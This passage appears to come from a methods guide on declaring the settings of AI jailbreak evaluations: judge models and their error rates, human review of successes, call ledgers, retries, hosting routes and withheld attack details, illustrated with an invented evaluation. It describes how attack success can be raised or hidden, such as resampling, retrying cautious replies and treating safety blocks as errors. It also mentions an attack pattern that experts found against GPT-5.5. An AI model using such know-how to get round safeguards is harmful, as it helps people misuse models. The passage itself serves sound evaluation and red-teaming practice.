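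The single-attempt formula doesn't correct the headline rate of 23%. Inserting the same error rates would give (0.23 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 24.7%, which raises a rate that is already too high. The formula fails here because the 1% is an error rate per response, while the 23% is a share of goals. Evaluators could replace *t* and *f* with error rates for whole goals, but those depend on the attempt budget, the stopping rule and how the errors cluster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the complete procedure. With only 46 successes, it is easier to have people read them.

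### Reviewing the 46 successes

In the invented evaluation, human reviewers confirmed 30 of the judge's 46 successes, so the confirmed success rate is 15% of goals (95% Wilson interval 10.7% to 20.6%). The other 16 were false positives, which made up about a third of the judge's successes but only 0.9% of the roughly 1,709 harmless responses.

The confirmed rate matches the other laboratory's 15%, but that laboratory may have allowed fewer attempts and may not have had people check its successes. The match therefore doesn't show that the two targets are equally hard to attack.

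The 15% may be slightly low, because the false positives ended work on 16 goals early. Those goals probably lost about 90 attempts in total, which would have produced one or two more successes at the confirmed success rate per attempt. Evaluators can avoid this loss by reviewing each reported success during the run and resuming work on the goal if reviewers reject the success.

Missed successes are a bigger gap, because reviewers who read only the responses the judge accepted can find its false positives but none of the harmful responses it rejected. In Gao's test, Qwen2.5-7B missed more than four-fifths of the harmful responses, but reviewers would have confirmed 94% of the successes it found and might have concluded that it was an excellent judge.

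The reviewers therefore also need a random sample of rejected responses. Since the headline rate is a share of goals, they can choose goals at random from the 154 without a success and read all ten responses to each. If they do this for 50 goals and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed successes on no more than about seven of the 154 goals, which would raise the rate from 15% to 18.5%. Reading these 500 responses takes far more work than reading the 46, but the 15% is only a lower bound without them.

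### One judge, several judges or people

Evaluators often use a panel of judge models to reduce errors. The effect depends on how they combine the votes. The following table assumes that each judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that the judges make their errors independently:

| Rule for a success | Real successes accepted | Safe goals wrongly marked within ten attempts |
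|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 90% | 9.6% |
| At least two of three accept | 97% | 0.3% |
| All three accept | 73% | Almost none |
| Any of three accepts | 99.9% | 26% |

If the number of judges is even, the report also needs a rule for ties. If a tie counts as a failure, two such judges together accept only 81% of real successes. If it counts as a success, they accept 99%, but their false-positive rate nearly doubles.

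Real panels make more errors than the table shows, because language models often make the same mistakes. If all three judges share half of their false positives, a majority vote wrongly flags about 5% of safe goals instead of 0.3%. Anand compared judges of general chatbot quality and found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Three models from one developer may therefore give little more evidence than one.

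Anand also shows why a longer test can't replace a second judge. Some judges favour particular systems, and a single judge repeats its preference on every item. Adding judges reduces the variance from this source, but adding items doesn't. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77, and one judge couldn't reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of items. Better instructions and a different scale reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3, so evaluators should improve the instructions before adding judges. These results may not hold for safety verdicts, because Anand's judges gave quality scores from 0 to 5.

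A judge from the target's own developer may also be biased. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, mentions studies in which judge models gave higher grades to outputs from their own family. In a safety evaluation, using a related judge could raise or lower the measured attack success rate. A judge that overrates how specific and convincing a related model's answers are would make that model look easier to attack. A judge trained with the same idea of acceptable content as the target might overlook the failures the target tends to make. A developer also has an interest in a low rate. A judge from another company would help with all three problems. Evaluators who use a related judge should say so and have people review a larger sample.

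*JailbreakBench* uses an open model, Llama-3-70B, as its judge because other researchers can run it themselves and it performed about as well as GPT-4. An open judge also remains available even if its developer withdraws it. But attackers can study its weights, as Gao's test of the HarmBench classifier showed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Gao's check of 80 responses, the harmless framing misled one of the two annotators twice, as it had the judge models. Three people labelled each response in JailbreakQR, one of the two sets of responses Mu used, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Expertise matters more for technical goals. In tests by the research organisation RAND, the best automated grader matched or exceeded a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. A report should state how many people reviewed each response,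 what they knew about the subject, whether they could see the judge's verdict and how they settled disagreements.

For most evaluations, a single well-tested judge model, with human review of every success and a sample of failures, is probably better than a large panel of judge models with no human review. When there are thousands of successes, reviewing them all is impractical, and a panel can help find the doubtful cases for people to read.

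### Separating noise from bias

When a judge and a human reviewer disagree, evaluators need to know whether the disagreement is random or systematic, because taking more votes reduces only random errors. The usual measures of agreement don't distinguish the two. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical framework for telling them apart.

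Like the statistical model that NIST tested on benchmark results, the framework estimates several influences on each result together, but it includes the judge among them. For yes-or-no safety verdicts on two targets, a suitable version would be:

log-odds of "success" = baseline + judge + target + (judge × target)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a "success" verdict to the probability of a "failure" verdict. The judge term measures how lenient or strict each judge is overall, counting human reviewers as judges. The target term measures how often each target's responses receive a "success" verdict, after adjusting for differences between judges. The last term shows whether a particular judge treats one target differently from the other. Evaluators can add terms for the goal or for the length of the response. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range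 of plausible values for each term.

In one example, human and automated graders agreed less than they would have by chance. Using the framework, the researchers traced most of the disagreement to the humans' consistently higher scores. Agreement rose sharply after they removed that difference. An evaluator with this result would revise the judge's instructions or threshold, because asking the same judge to vote again would not remove the difference.

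The judge × target term matters most for comparing models. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of one target's harmless responses as successful attacks, but 3% of another's, perhaps because the second target often discusses a dangerous topic at length before declining to help. Over ten attempts per goal, the judge would wrongly mark 9.6% of goals as achieved for the first target and 26% for the second, even if both were perfectly safe. Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on only one target would leave much of this gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against sharing a calibration between models for the same reason.

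All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect, not how biased real safety judges are. The framework also requires people to grade some of the judged responses from every target in the comparison, and it treats their grades as the standard. If an evaluator has reviewed only 30 responses, the ranges will be too wide to rule out a serious bias.

### The fields to declare

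For the invented evaluation, the entries on the judge would be:

- Model: the name and dated version, from a different developer than the target.
- Instructions: the full text, including the definition of success and the treatment of partial answers.
- Input: the goal and the target's complete final output, without the attacker's messages.
- Scale and threshold: a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a success.
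- Settings and votes: temperature 0 and one verdict per response, so no rule for ties is necessary.
- Unreadable verdicts: the software asks again up to twice, and then a person decides. Every verdict in this run was readable at the first request.
- Human review: two reviewers with relevant expertise read all 46 successes, mixed with all 500 responses to 50 randomly chosen goals without a success. They didn't know the judge's verdicts, and a third person settled disagreements.
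- Result of the review: 30 of the 46 successes confirmed and no missed successes found in the sample. The judge's false-positive rate was about 0.9% per response.
- Success rates: 23% of goals according to the judge and 15% after human review, with a 95% interval of 10.7% to 20.6% for the confirmed rate.

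## How to count and declare upstream calls

The invented evaluation made 1,739 attempts, but its software sent 5,342 requests to model services. Most of the difference is expected, since every attempt needs an attacker to write it and a judge to score it. The request count is mainly useful for checking the rest of the declaration, because a mismatch between requests and attempts often points to something the report left out.

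### What counts as a call

An upstream call is one request that the evaluation's software sends to a model service. If a request fails and the software sends it again, that counts as two calls. The term isn't standardised, and papers on attacks more often count "queries", which can mean something else. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing attacks, defines its query count as the number of forward passes, or runs of an input through the model's network. A model normally needs one forward pass for each token it writes, so on a literal reading, a single call that returns 500 tokens would count as about 500 queries.

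Evaluators should separate the calls by role:

- Target calls draw responses from the system under test. An attempt with a five-turn conversation needs five.
- Attacker calls write or revise attacks, including drafts that never reach the target.
- Judge calls produce verdicts. Scores that go back to the attacker as feedback belong on a separate line from final verdicts.
- Filter calls screen inputs or outputs with another model. Evaluators can count them only if they run the filter themselves.
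- Simulated-user calls occur in tests of agents, where a model may play the customer.

Calls need to be sorted by role as well as by model name, because one model can have several roles. In the rewording attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target model also reworded the requests and checked its own replies for refusals. It could therefore receive about 75 calls per goal, of which only 25 were attacks.

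The outcome of each call matters too. A call succeeds if it returns an answer the evaluation can use, and fails if it returns an error or nothing. A retry should be linked to the failed call it replaces.

Cached calls need more care, because "caching" can mean two things. With prompt caching, the service reuses its earlier work on the beginning of an input but still generates a new answer, so only the cost changes. With response caching, it returns a saved answer, as Anand's judge models did. This would ruin the repeated-request baseline, because all ten requests would amount to one attempt.

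### The ledger of the invented evaluation

In the invented evaluation, each conversation has one message and one reply, so every attempt needs one usable answer from each of the three models. The software resent 61 requests that the target's service failed to answer, and the attacker refused 64 times before writing an attack.

| Role | Answers used | Answers discarded | Failed calls | Total calls |
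|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1,739 | 0 | 61 | 1,800 |
| Attacker | 1,739 | 64 | 0 | 1,803 |
| Judge | 1,739 | 0 | 0 | 1,739 |
| All | 5,217 | 64 | 61 | 5,342 |

The target's refusals are in the first column because they are results, unlike the attacker's.

To reconcile the ledger, a reader works from the goals towards the calls. The 46 judged successes took 199 attempts and the other 154 goals took ten each, which makes 1,739 for all 200 goals. For the target, the general rule is:

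target calls = attempts × turns per attempt × responses drawn per turn + failed calls

Here that gives 1,739 × 1 × 1 + 61 = 1,800. Subtracting 64 refusals from the attacker's 1,803 calls also leaves 1,739. The judge made 1,739 calls too, giving one verdict per response.

The evaluators should also compare their own log with the provider's usage record, because a library in their software may resend requests without logging them. If the provider lists only the requests it answered, its total for the target would be 1,739.

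The ledger also helps to estimate how many calls an attacker would need. An attacker could read the answers without a judge model, so the estimate excludes judge calls. The 30 successes that people confirmed then took about 3,600 calls, or 120 each.

### What a mismatch can reveal

Suppose the software had drawn three responses to each attack and shown the judge only the most harmful-looking one. The report could still give a limit of ten attempts per goal and 1,739 verdicts, but the target would have produced 5,217 responses. The published attack that drew 392 responses per request would stand out even more in a ledger.

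Extra attacker calls can increase the work behind each attack without changing the number of attacks the target faces. If the attacker had written 20 drafts for every attempt and sent only the best, it would have made about 35,000 calls, but the target would still have faced 1,739 attacks. The attempt budget would be accurate, but comparing the result with that of an attacker that sends its first draft would be misleading, because each attack would have taken much more work. Nguyen and colleagues warn that equal numbers of responses can require unequal computation for this reason.

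A mismatch can have more than one cause. Three target answers per verdict, for example, could come from hidden resampling or from three-turn conversations. The ledger therefore has to list the number of turns and the number of responses per turn.

### Retries and errors

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) describe how unrecorded retries weakened their results. IB², or IBIB, is a protocol for testing AI systems on office work such as spreadsheets and databases. The researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, but they didn't test its products in this paper.

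The researchers' software could resend a failed request up to three times, but a task's record didn't show successful retries. They know that one system had two such retries, but not on which tasks. Depending on the tasks, the two retries could have changed its score by as much as 1.3 to 2.9 points out of 100. That system's scores also defined two of the boundaries between groups of leading systems, and the confidence intervals for those gaps had lower ends of only 0.11 and 0.05 points. Partly for this reason, the researchers stopped treating the groups as distinct. They had no complete count of such retries for the other ten systems. They now want every result to include its number of requests, even if nothing failed, so that nobody mistakes a missing number for zero.

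A retry is harmless if the decision to resend doesn't depend on the target's answer. After a timeout, nobody has seen a reply, so resending the request doesn't give the attacker another attempt. Resending it because the reply looked too short or too cautious does. In the IB² protocol, the software that decides on retries can see what kind of failure occurred but not the correct answer or the score. Safety evaluators could go further and hide the target's text from it as well as the verdict.

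Some services also return an error when a safety filter blocks a request. Stenstrom and colleagues treat a refusal or safety stop returned this way as the system's answer and keep it in the score. They were testing ability, but the rule is even more important in a safety evaluation. If the 61 failed calls in the invented evaluation had been safety blocks, the target would have stopped 61 attacks and the software would have given the attacker 61 extra tries. The true number of attempts would have been 1,800, and some goals would have had more than the permitted ten.

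### Crashed goals and the denominator

Suppose the software had crashed while working on 20 of the 154 unsuccessful goals, and the evaluators had left those goals out. The confirmed success rate would then be 30 of 180 goals (16.7%) instead of 30 of 200 (15%). A reader who saw only "30 of 180" couldn't detect the omission, but a call log with goal identifiers would contain requests for all 200 goals.

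The better denominator depends on when the crashes happened. If the software crashed before the first attempt, the target was never tested on those goals, and 16.7% is a reasonable estimate as long as the crashes had nothing to do with the goals. If it crashed after nine attempts, almost all the attempts allowed for those goals had already failed, so 15% is closer. Without the crashes, the rate would have been between 15%, if none of the 20 crashed goals had produced a success, and 25% (50 of 200), if all of them had. A report should give the number of crashed goals and both extremes.

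Crashes are often related to the result. A long harmful answer may exceed a time limit that a short refusal would not, so leaving out timeouts would remove successful attempts and make the target look safer.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on language models and defences against them, one set of successes produces three different rates. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried an attack in which an assistant model writes part of the text on 100 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the assistant, the attack succeeded on 42 requests:

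| What the rate covers | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 42.0% |
| Requests with a completed output | 97 | 43.3% |
| Requests for which the assistant didn't refuse | 86 | 48.8% |

The paper gives the basis for each figure, so none is wrong. The 48.8% measures how well the attack works once the assistant cooperates, while the 42.0% measures what someone using that assistant would achieve.

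Leaving out failures can also change a ranking. In the IB² tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth of 11 systems with 78.65 points. When the researchers counted only valid responses, it scored 90.10 and came first. In all 11 of its invalid responses, it had used up its tool calls without giving a final answer, so removing them ignored the system's own mistakes. An attack that runs out of budget should likewise count as a failure and stay in the denominator, because the limit was part of the test.

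### Two tools that record the work

Hong and colleagues built PromptSecurity, an open-source platform that keeps an audit record for each combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. The record contains the prompts, responses and verdicts, every component's settings, the dataset identifiers, the running time, the timestamps, and the numbers of queries and assistant-model calls. In the published results, each output has a status field and separate counts of target queries and assistant calls, which provide much of what a call ledger needs.

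The paper's summary tables are harder to use for this purpose. Their "logged queries" are whatever number each attack's code returns, which may include calls to assistants and judges. PAIR, an attack in which an assistant model writes the prompts, averages 1.0 logged query per request. That figure can't include both the assistant's call and the target's, so it apparently leaves one out, while the figures for other attacks may include both. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the counts aren't always limited to calls to the target.

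Hong and colleagues' headline total of 166,200 evaluations also excludes the queries that attacks make while searching for a prompt. One attack, AutoDAN, averaged about 166 logged queries per request on the open models, so the total number of queries must have been much higher. They recommend that researchers publish failed executions and query traces along with their results.

*AdversariaLLM* measures effort in queries, elapsed time and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs). The toolbox separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling responses to it. An attack that makes small random changes to a request needs little search but many responses, while one that computes a string of characters needs more search but fewer responses. A combined total would hide this difference. In the invented evaluation, these two kinds of effort are harder to separate,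 because each response from the target both counts as an attempt and helps the attacker write the next one.

The AdversariaLLM toolbox's format for saved results has fields for time and FLOPs at every step but none for the number of queries, which a reader would have to reconstruct from the steps and saved outputs. Still, the paper finds that only one of four other frameworks, garak, recorded effort at all, and then only as the elapsed time of a whole run. AdversariaLLM currently works mainly with models that researchers run themselves. For a model behind a commercial service, researchers can measure time but not FLOPs.

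### One model name, several servers

The figure of 1,800 target calls is correct only if every call reached the same target, which a model's name doesn't guarantee. Several companies may host the same open model, each with its own software, numerical precision and limits on input and output length. An intermediary such as OpenRouter forwards each request to one of these hosts and may choose another if the first is unavailable. Some set-ups switch to a different model, known as a fallback model.

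Stenstrom and colleagues call the path to a model its serving route. They ran the same 128 tasks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B through three hosts, all at the same stated precision:

| Host | Limit found | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | At most four images per request, when the test required 13 | 26.12 |
| CoreWeave | Answers cut off at 32,768 tokens, despite an advertised limit of 262,144 | 62.25 |
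| A third host, unnamed because its terms prohibit benchmarking | None in the preliminary checks | 68.27 |

The test ran only once per host, so the gap between 62 and 68 may be due to chance, though the 26 probably isn't. The tasks measured ability, and few safety evaluations send 13 images at once, so these gaps don't indicate how much a host would change an attack success rate. But a host that cuts off long answers or adds its own filter could make a target look safer by removing harmful text before the judge reads it.

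The IB² protocol treats the system under test as a combination of model version, route, precision, reasoning effort, input and output limits, tools, required output format and test software. Under the protocol, evaluators must switch off fallbacks and send harmless trial requests to check that the returned model and provider match those requested. They must not combine results from two routes into one score.

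These checks find only the problems they test for. One system passed all ten and then returned 24 answers in the wrong format during the test itself. Even with open models, a host may not disclose its software version or hardware. Stenstrom and colleagues found no published benchmark in which a host's limitation had been attributed to the model, though they note that leaderboards lack the records that would reveal this error.

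A retry can reach a different model, because a fallback takes over when the usual server fails. If another model had answered the 61 retries in the invented evaluation, 3.5% of the attempts would have tested the wrong model. Evaluators can rule this out by recording the model version returned with each response.

### What the number of calls leaves out

Calls can differ greatly in size. In the IB² tests, the average output per task ranged from about 5,100 to 19,300 tokens across systems. Reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, made up between 54% and 97% of the output tokens for the ten systems that reported it separately. One system didn't. Providers often bill for reasoning without showing it.

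A provider can also generate several answers inside its service and return only one, which looks like a single call from outside. If the target works this way for all its customers, the hidden sampling is part of the system under test and the attempt count is still correct. If the attacker or judge works this way, it uses more computation than the ledger shows.

A count of calls may leave out work done on the evaluators' own machines. The character-string attack in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had 512 candidate strings at each of its 250 steps, so it could examine up to 128,000 candidates for each goal.

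Reporting other fields fills part of this gap. Input and output token counts for each role indicate the amount of work better than call counts do, and the reasoning-effort setting helps to explain the totals. Elapsed time and cost are easy to record, but time includes waiting for a busy server, and prices change. FLOPs suit models that the evaluators run themselves. If some calls return no usage data, the totals are lower bounds and the report should label them as such, as Stenstrom and colleagues do for costs. None of these fields shows sampling inside a provider's service, which only the provider can disclose.

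### The fields to declare

For the invented evaluation, the entries on upstream calls would be:

- Scope: the main run on 200 goals. The tuning on 40 development goals and the repeated-request baseline have their own ledgers.
- Calls by role: 1,800 to the target, 1,803 to the attacker and 1,739 to the judge, for a total of 5,342. The evaluators ran no filters or simulated users.
- Failures and retries: 61 target calls failed because of timeouts or overloaded servers, and none was a safety block. The software could resend a request up to three times and decided without access to the target's text or the verdict.
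- Discarded answers: 64 refusals by the attacker.
- Caching: response caching was off, and every response had a different identification number.
- Goals: all 200 goals ran to a success or to ten attempts, and the evaluators excluded none.
- Route: the developer's own service, with no fallback model. The returned model version was the same in all 1,739 responses.
- Tokens: about 11 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, with a breakdown by role. The target's provider includes hidden reasoning in its output total but doesn't list it separately.

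## What makes attacker and judge settings hard to report

The invented evaluation has an entry in almost every field, but evaluators of real systems may not know a setting or may not be free to publish it. Even a complete entry becomes less useful when the provider changes or withdraws the model it describes.

### Models that change or disappear

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight open models describe the structure of a prompt. The tests ran on one commercial service and ended in mid-June 2026. By mid-August the service had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody can repeat the study there. Anyone who can download the weights can run these models elsewhere, though the results may differ. Users don't have that option when a provider withdraws a closed model.

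Providers routinely withdraw AI models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. For 41.6% of these mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

The first precaution is to record a dated model version, because names such as "latest" point to whichever model the provider has currently assigned to them. A report that uses such a name should say which model it pointed to, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) does in recording that "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout its data collection in July. Dated versions can also become unavailable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) set out to compare judges from different years, but used only OpenAI models because five dated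 Anthropic models no longer responded. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can also change its safety policies without changing the address that customers use. Such a change could affect an attack success rate more than a small change in the weights would.

If a model is withdrawn in the middle of a run, the error can look like a result. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found applications that caught the error from a retired model and passed it on as if the model had written it. In an attack evaluation, the judge would probably mark the error message as harmless, which would make the target look safer.

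Evaluators can't prevent any of this, but they can keep every response. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to redo several analyses after the withdrawals. Sarkar estimates that with only summary tables, nobody could have checked half the paper. But the software started saving outputs partway through the study, so there were none for one of the eight models, a gap that logging from the first call would have avoided.

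Another team can apply a different judge to stored responses, but early stopping limits this. If an attack stopped at a success that the new judge rejects, the record has no later attempts at that goal. Stored responses also can't show how a newer version of the target would behave.

### Checking whether the judge has changed

Evaluators can detect a change in the judge by sending it the same human-labelled responses at the start and end of a run. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating such a check whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change.

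*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models as graders of school essays. In all five pairs of older and newer models compared, scores shifted between the two models, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest would have needed about 100. Sunkavalli also sent a separate set of 12 essays to every judge three times, which showed that the provider had closed access to one judge during the study.

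Safety verdicts need larger sets of responses, because a yes or no carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If a judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3%, the judge would make about ten more errors on 500 harmless responses, but on average less than one more on 20. In the invented evaluation, people have read 546 responses, which is probably enough to notice such a rise. But only 30 of those are harmful, too few to detect a small fall in recall.

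A fixed set of labelled items also helps show whether the judge or the target caused a change in success rate between two runs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge regularly rescore such a set while monitoring a system. Because the items never change, only a change in the judge can move their scores beyond chance. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Running a significance test after every new result, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Li's tests used ratings of general answers and summaries, so the detection rate may differ for safety verdicts.

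Evaluators can check whether the target has changed by rerunning a fixed set of attack prompts. They first need to know how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. A clear difference in a later sample then means that something in the service has changed, but evaluators can't tell from it whether the provider changed the weights, a filter or the server software.

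The best protection against a provider withdrawing the main judge is to use an open-weight judge as well. Evaluators can store its weights with the results and have it score every response alongside the main judge. If the provider withdraws the main judge, another team can still use the open-weight judge to compare old and new responses on the same scale. The open-weight judge may be less accurate, so its verdicts are better for detecting change than for setting the headline rate.

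Evaluators should give the dates of the first and last model calls, because results from hosted models are what Hong and colleagues call "timestamp-anchored measurements".

### Settings that only the provider knows

A provider may screen inputs and outputs, add its own instructions or limit the model's reasoning without telling customers. If the evaluators leave such a field blank, readers can't tell whether the setting was off, whether nobody looked or whether the evaluators know the answer and can't publish it. The entry should make this clear:

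| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The evaluators set it or confirmed it | Judge temperature: 0 |
| Default | They sent no value and the provider chose one | Reasoning effort: default on the test dates |
| Unknown | They tried to find out and failed | Output filter on the target: the provider didn't answer |
| Withheld | They know but don't publish it, for a stated reason | Filter threshold: confidential under the contract |
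| Not applicable | The set-up has no such setting | Rule for ties: only one judge |

Evaluators can honestly report a setting as "unknown", but readers still can't tell how much it affected the results. If the evaluators don't know whether a filter replaced some of the target's answers, their success rate describes the model together with whatever the provider ran around it. Two teams that both list the filter as unknown may have tested under different conditions.

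Some settings that the provider seems to be hiding are in the evaluators' own software. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar reported that models from two developers were inaccessible, but the more likely cause was a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own program, which recorded slow answers as failed connections. When Sarkar later tested 11 models with different output limits, eight failed to return a valid answer within 1,500 tokens but succeeded with 8,000.

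Judges can run into the same problem, as Anand's did. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave one judge model a higher limit than the others for this reason. Evaluators should therefore list their own time and token limits before they attribute a missing answer to the provider.

### Prompts and answers that are risky to publish

Publishing a working attack, or the answer it produces, can help people misuse a model. Publishing test items also makes a test less useful, because developers can train on them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for withholding much of their method in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. This benchmark applied known attacks to 264 harmful requests to test eight open-weight models.

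MLCommons publishes the broad categories of attack, the stages of the judging process, the scoring rubric and the judge's measured error rates. It withholds the specific attacks, prompts and code, and the judge's component models, instructions, thresholds and rules for combining verdicts. It keeps full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

This is probably the most careful treatment of the problem in any 2026 benchmark, but it leaves a discrepancy that readers can't resolve. In a separate test on 859 responses, the judge wrongly marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses as unsafe, even if every model had behaved perfectly. The reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The test responses may have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, but outsiders can't check this because they can't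 run the judge.

The benchmark also shows how much readers depend on evaluators to report their own mistakes. MLCommons had a rule against testing any model that had helped create the attacks, but discovered after the run that one tested model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had done so. Maple and colleagues disclose this and estimate that the effect was too small to change the model's grade. No reader could have noticed the overlap, because the attack's identity is secret.

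A trusted reviewer can look for such problems in the full record. So far, a member organisation has reviewed MLCommons' attack implementations, but a reviewer with no connection to the benchmark would be more convincing. The reviewer should publish a list of what they checked, for example whether the settings match the log, the call counts add up and a sample of verdicts is reasonable. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "independently reviewed" means more than that someone read the summary. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and a small evaluator may not find anyone willing to do the work.

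To test a hosted model, evaluators have to send even secret prompts to whoever runs it. MLCommons left closed models out of this release partly because open weights let it control who could keep the data. Evaluators who test a closed model can ask its provider to delete the prompts, but they can't easily confirm that it has.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash helps with the narrower problem of showing that nobody has altered a withheld file. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file with the same hash.

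In the invented evaluation, the evaluators could publish a hash of the 200 goals and the judge's instructions before the run, and a hash of the complete log afterwards. A reviewer who later receives the files can recompute the hashes. If they match the published ones, the files haven't changed since the evaluators hashed them.

But a matching hash doesn't show that the evaluators used those goals, that the log is complete or that the responses came from the target named in the report. Someone can hash an invented log too. A hash also carries no date, so the evaluators need to publish it somewhere that records the time reliably. If they ran the evaluation three times, they could hash all three logs and later show only the one they liked best. A report should therefore list every hash the evaluators published for the project, including those for unused runs.

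Short or predictable files need extra protection. If a file contains only the name of the judge model, a reader can hash every likely name and see which one matches. The evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and giving that string only to the reviewer. If they hash the record for each goal separately, each with its own random string, they can also release one record without revealing the others.

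Some evaluators already use hashes for the simpler purpose of confirming that two teams have the same data, without committing anyone to a secret file. *JudgeArena* (2026), a paper on software for running judge models, describes logging hashes of the datasets. Sunkavalli couldn't redistribute one set of essays, so the published materials include a program that verifies the reader's own copy by its checksum, a short string that works much like a hash.

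### Commercial secrets and contracts

A company that sells safety testing may not want to reveal its attacker or judge. But a report that lists only "a proprietary attacker model" omits a choice that can change the success rate substantially. When Hong and colleagues changed only the assistant model in their attack on Qwen3-8B, the success rate ranged from 27%, with Qwen3-8B itself as the assistant, to 61% with Vicuna-13B, an older open model that never refused to help.

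The company can run a public attacker on the same goals with the same attempt budget and report both success rates. If the public attacker succeeds on 10% of the goals and the private one on 23%, readers have a reference point that other laboratories can reproduce. Readers still can't tell whether the private attacker would have the same advantage against another target.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often receive limited access to the model, little information and too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a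 week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one before:

- Level 1: the evaluators can query the model, see its reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. They receive the system prompt and a list of safeguards, among other basic information.
- Level 2: they can also train the model on their own data, change how it samples tokens and see their probabilities. They receive details of the developer's own evaluation methods.
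- Level 3: they can examine the model's internal calculations, and they receive filter thresholds and full internal reports.

A report could state the evaluators' level of access in a few words, which would explain many of its unknown entries. For example, evaluators who can switch filters off can report success rates with and without them, while others may have to write "unknown".

Giving evaluators more access won't necessarily lead to fuller public reports. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards that could make companies more willing to share information, so evaluators may learn more about a target but be allowed to disclose less. They mention that OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which has some value, but readers can't check it.

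The paper is limited evidence on this point because it deals mainly with tests for dangerous abilities, relies on public information about access, and gives no figures on how often contracts prevent evaluators from publishing a setting. Evaluators can probably protect themselves best by agreeing, before they start work, on which fields they may publish. The contract should at least allow them to say that they withheld something and why. The report should also state whether the developer could review or change the text.

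OpenAI, whose models outside evaluators test, published its own reporting recommendations in May 2026. Reports should describe the claim under test, the tasks, the tested system and its safeguards, the methods for drawing out behaviour, and the checks for misleading results. They should also give the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, retries, time and cost. These items cover much of what a declaration needs, but none is specifically for the judge, although OpenAI does ask for the scoring method when a report compares systems.

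All of these details are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether a concern justifies withholding a detail. A developer has an obvious interest in deciding this itself. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex as a possible shared set-up for comparing different companies' models. Testing a model with the software its customers use is reasonable, but a rival's model may do less well in software that OpenAI built, and OpenAI benefits if Codex becomes the standard. Evaluators can accept the advice on reporting and still use someone else's software to compare models.

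### Human methods

A skilled human attacker may change approach many times in an hour and be unable to say afterwards why one idea worked. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which experts from the UK AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. The experts then used Codex to build software that applied the pattern automatically, including in long tasks with tools.

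A report can separate the discovery of such an attack from its use. For the discovery, the evaluators can keep dated notes and full transcripts, and report how many hours passed before the first success. Once the attack is in software, they can freeze that version and measure its success rate as they would for any other automated attack. They should also say who chose the goals, since in this case it was the target's developer.

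The frozen attack's success rate measures how well the attack works, but not how hard it was to find. An equally skilled team with the same number of hours might find a working attack in a day or find nothing in a month. Measuring how much the time varies would require several teams working independently, which few evaluators can afford.

### The cost of keeping full records

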